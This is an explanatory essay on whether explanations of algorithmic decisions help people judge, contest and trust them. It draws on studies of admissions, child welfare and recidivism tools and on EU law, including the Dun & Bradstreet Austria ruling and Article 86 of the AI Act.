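Average trust cannot show whether an explanation helps people tell correct decisions from wrong ones. Suppose an algorithm is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a reviewer accepts 60% of the correct decisions and 60% of the wrong ones, or 42 and 18. An explanation that raises both rates to 80% increases these numbers to 56 and 24, so trust rises, but the reviewer also accepts six more wrong decisions. A different explanation might help the reviewer accept 49 correct decisions and only 11 wrong ones, while overall acceptance stays at 60%. A study that finds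 no effect on average trust, as the 2019 study did, could miss this improvement.

To detect unwarranted trust, researchers have to vary how reliable the algorithm is, or compare people's responses to its correct and incorrect outputs. Röber and colleagues did not vary their model's accuracy, so they say they cannot tell whether the additional trust was warranted. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) tested a loan algorithm that was about 90% accurate and a deliberately flawed one that was about 65% accurate. He reports that participants accepted the flawed one more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The study had only 15 participants across four types of explanation, so this result is little more than a reason to run a proper test. In the 2025 experiment with biased models, by contrast, people with a better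 understanding of the models trusted them less.

Letting people change the inputs can also expose a fault. One participant in the diabetes study by Ngai and colleagues lowered the patient's weight and saw the predicted risk go up. Another found that smoking made no difference. Both said such results reduced their trust. Their distrust may have been justified, because the tool changed weight while holding related values such as cholesterol fixed, so it could give the model combinations unlike those in its training data. But the participants were judging the model by their own expectations, which can also be wrong. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people with interactive explanations made more mistakes when they disagreed with the algorithm.

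## What the findings mean for explaining and contesting decisions

Cheng and colleagues wanted their results to help organisations explain decisions to the people affected. Their participants had reasons to distrust the admissions algorithm that understanding it better did not remove. Even so, the researchers argued that returning to wholly human decisions would not serve society, because it would lose the efficiency of automated ones. To address the distrust, they suggested having people handle exceptional cases while the algorithm provided consistency and speed, and letting people appeal against an algorithm's decision.

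The experiment tested neither proposal. It also did not compare the algorithm with a human admissions committee, so it offers no evidence on efficiency. The proposals do respond to what participants said, for example that an algorithm cannot recognise special circumstances and that an applicant cannot argue with it. Cheng and colleagues presented appeals mainly as a remedy for distrust, but appeals are also needed because decisions can be wrong. If someone types in the wrong test score, an algorithm may reject an applicant who trusts it completely.

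### Understanding, contesting and judging

A person may want an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it, or to judge whether anyone should use the algorithm. Each purpose requires different information. In the invented example of the three-attribute model, an applicant with a 5 for the second attribute got a weak accept, and a 7 would have earned a strong accept. An applicant who knows this understands the decision fairly well.

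An applicant's grounds for contesting a decision depend on facts that the interface does not show. If the university recorded a 5 when the true value was 7, she has good grounds for an appeal. If the 5 is correct, she can still argue that the attribute should not count, or that illness explains the low value. To do that, she needs to know why the university uses the attribute, and someone who can change the decision has to listen. To judge whether the university should use the algorithm at all, she would want to know how often it makes mistakes, whom they affect and how the university would otherwise choose.

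The 2019 quiz tested only whether participants understood how the algorithm treats fictional applicants. They did not have to find an error in a profile or decide whether a rejection was justified. Cheng and colleagues also explained only the finished model, not how developers train it. Their explanations therefore left out the choice of what to predict, which may be the most disputable part of a profiling algorithm. Someone could answer all twelve questions correctly without being able to say whether the algorithm predicts the right thing.

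### Adding people to the decision

Wang and colleagues tested whether human involvement makes an algorithm seem fairer. In their experiment on access to better-paid tasks, some participants read that staff considered each of the algorithm's decisions, while others read that the algorithm decided alone. Some also read that the organisation published the algorithm's features, optimisation process and accuracy, while others read that it published nothing.

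Among the 579 participants, neither description had a detectable effect on average. Human review raised perceived fairness by an estimated 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.11), so a large benefit is unlikely. By contrast, receiving a "fail" lowered the rating by 1.04 points, and unequal error rates between demographic groups lowered it by 0.41.

This counts against the idea that people will accept an algorithm more readily once humans are involved, but the test was weak. Participants read a single sentence about staff review and never dealt with a reviewer. Wang and colleagues suspected that some did not believe the descriptions. Participants also disagreed about whether human involvement helps. One wanted human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought the process was fair because no employee could make an error. A real appeal, in which someone hears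 the applicant's case and can reverse the result, might have a much larger effect.

Openness did matter when the algorithm was biased. Unequal error rates reduced perceived fairness by about half a point more when participants read that the organisation published details. Wang and colleagues suggest that openness leads people to expect more fairness. An organisation with a biased algorithm may therefore lose approval by being open about it, but that is not a good reason to withhold information from the people affected.

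The people who review an algorithm's output need explanations too. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues interviewed twelve call screeners and supervisors at the child welfare office in Allegheny County, whose algorithm the 2019 paper cited as an example. The tool gives each report of possible maltreatment a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will be living in care within two years. Staff decide whether to investigate, but a supervisor who wants to dismiss a case with a score of 18 or more must go through an override process.

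The county thus already had the kind of arrangement that Cheng and colleagues proposed, with people handling the exceptions. One worker recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who got a low score because the treatment records were in another county. Staff decided to investigate anyway. But workers had been told little about how the tool worked, so it was hard for them to know when to overrule it.

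Kawakami and colleagues discussed ten possible changes to the tool with the workers, mostly as sketches. All eight workers who saw a version with adjustable inputs expected it to help, which fits the 2019 finding in favour of interactive explanations. Participants in 2019 changed inputs to learn how the algorithm worked, but the workers also wanted to correct what it took into account. They mentioned dead relatives whom they had to include, and a father who had been in jail ten years earlier but had since rebuilt his life. To prevent abuse, they suggested that supervisors should see both the original and the adjusted score, and one supervisor wanted written reasons for every change. With these additions, an interactive explanation becomes part of a procedure for contesting a score. However, the researchers did not interview any families, and a family would benefit only if a worker took up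 its case.

Another sketch resembled the 2019 black-box static version and showed what had happened in similar past cases. Six of nine workers thought this would be at least somewhat useful, but several objected to comparing cases. "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case," said one supervisor. *Sibyl* (2021) reports the same objection from child welfare screeners who worked with a different research team. The screeners said their profession discourages basing decisions on seemingly similar cases because doing so can entrench bias, and the team left the display out of its formal user study. Browsing other cases did little to improve understanding in the 2019 study, and in child welfare it might also lead staff to repeat old mistakes.

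The interviews show what a dozen workers in one county wanted, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people predicting reoffending also found it useful to be able to change the algorithm's inputs, but this did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

### Judging whether to use the algorithm

All five workers who discussed the subject with Kawakami and colleagues agreed that the tool predicted a different risk from the one they were assessing. They wanted to know whether a child was in danger in the coming days or months, while the tool predicted removal from the home within two years. Another worker described neighbours who kept reporting each other out of spite, which raised the number of reports, and therefore the score, whatever happened in the home. A bar like the one in the 2019 white-box versions could show that earlier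 reports had raised the score, but only someone who knew about the feud could tell that those reports meant little.

People who object to how an algorithm balances different errors need to see the alternatives. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2020), Yu, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues let users compare many models for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Such a model can wrongly flag someone who would not reoffend, who may then stay in jail needlessly, or wrongly clear someone who would. Lowering the score at which the model flags a defendant reduces the number of people wrongly cleared but increases the number wrongly flagged. Treating demographic groups more equally can also increase the total number of errors.

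The researchers built their models from records of American defendants and measured inequality between two groups as:

disparity = max(|FP₁ − FP₀|, |FN₁ − FN₀|)

FP is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, FN is the number whom it wrongly clears, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. The disparity is the larger of the two gaps. The researchers kept only models that no other model beat on both disparity and total errors. Among these, reducing the disparity between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. The direction of this trade-off is more reliable than its size, because both totals seem too high. The paper gives an accuracy of about 72% for its basic model, which would mean roughly 860 errors among the 3,000 defendants in the data.

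Yu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 286 Mechanical Turk workers. One group explored the models in an interface that displayed the results as coloured dots, a second group read the same results as text, and a third had no interface. On two questions about the trade-offs, 56% of answers were correct in the group that saw dots, 66% in the group that read text, and 37% in the group with no interface. As with the 2019 white-box versions, people's ratings of their own understanding did not detectably improve.

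Participants who received a clear explanation of the trade-off between equality and accuracy still disagreed about which model to use. Of the participants, 22% chose the model with the smallest disparity, 17% chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose models in between. One of the six criminal justice experts the researchers interviewed likewise said that the interface "cannot help with the normative questions".

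Yu and colleagues also measured trust before and after people used the interface, which the 2019 study had not done. Trust rose for 22.3% of users and fell for 25.1%. The flat averages in the 2019 study may have hidden similar changes. Some of the changes that Yu and colleagues recorded were probably noise or caused by the questions themselves, because 30% of the people without an interface also changed their ratings. But several participants gave sensible reasons. One considered an accuracy of around 70% fairly good, while another thought it left too many errors. A third lost trust on realising that researchers could adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted. Two people may both understand the algorithm and still reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

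Choosing between models assumes that an agency will use one of them. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Zhu and her co-authors held seven workshops with 35 people who worked in the child welfare system or had been through it, and asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. The 2019 position against returning to human decisions had treated this question as largely settled.

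### The right to explanation in European law

Cheng and colleagues cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, as part of the justification for their study. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2019 legal scholars still disputed whether this was a right to explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble, which is not binding in itself. Article 22 lists safeguards such as human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but does not mention an explanation.

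In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right exists. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

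In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

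An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of such an explanation is to enable people to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step achieves this. In a case like CK's, the court said, the Austrian judges could consider it sufficient to give her a counterfactual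 explanation, which would tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

The ruling also limits companies' ability to withhold explanations by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found that an Austrian law generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

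### The four interfaces and the ruling

The judges' reasoning can help in assessing the four versions, although they did not rule on interface designs or rely on the 2019 study. The interactive versions come closest to the court's example, because a user can change an input and see whether the decision changes. But the judgment does not require companies to let people experiment. A short written statement of which changes would have led to a different decision might be enough, and would save the extra minutes that participants spent with the interactive tools.

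The white-box bar shows much of what a formula contains, including each attribute's contribution, in visual form. The GDPR's preamble recommends visualisation where appropriate. A court would have to decide whether fifteen coloured segments are concise and intelligible enough. The 2019 results suggest that the bar helps non-experts somewhat, so the court's objection to complex formulas need not rule out showing people the weights.

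The black-box static version fits the ruling less well. Other applicants' outcomes do not show a rejected applicant how the algorithm used her own data, and a display of real profiles could expose other people's personal information. The control page's list of attributes would help a person see which of her data the algorithm used, but not how it used them.

CK's case also raises two problems that the experiment could not address. One is whether the explanation is true. The 2019 participants could assume that the tool ran the same model that had made the decisions, because the researchers had built both. CK, however, had received information that did not match the assessment made for the phone company, and a clear explanation of the wrong calculation would not have helped her.

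The other problem is choosing which counterfactuals to show. According to the Vienna court's expert, the data behind CK's score included her date of birth, sex and address. If she learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she could not use this to improve her score, but she might have grounds to challenge the decision as discriminatory. A designer who wants to give useful advice might show applicants only the factors they can change, and so leave out the facts that matter most for contesting a decision.

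### Decisions that people make with an algorithm's help

The right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A university whose staff make every final decision could argue that it owes applicants no such explanation. The human involvement that Cheng and colleagues recommended might therefore weaken an applicant's legal claim, even if it improves the decision.

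Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right.

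The system must also fall under one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems intended to determine admission to educational institutions, so the 2019 scenario would be covered if it took place in the EU. Not every AI system used in education counts as high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

It is less clear when applicants can use this right. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed parts of the Act because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties attached to them now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and it is not among the exceptions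 to the general date of 2 August 2026 in the amended list reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The right already formally applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply to admissions software. A university could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to postpone the right. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR gives a rejected applicant the stronger claim if the algorithm alone made the decision.
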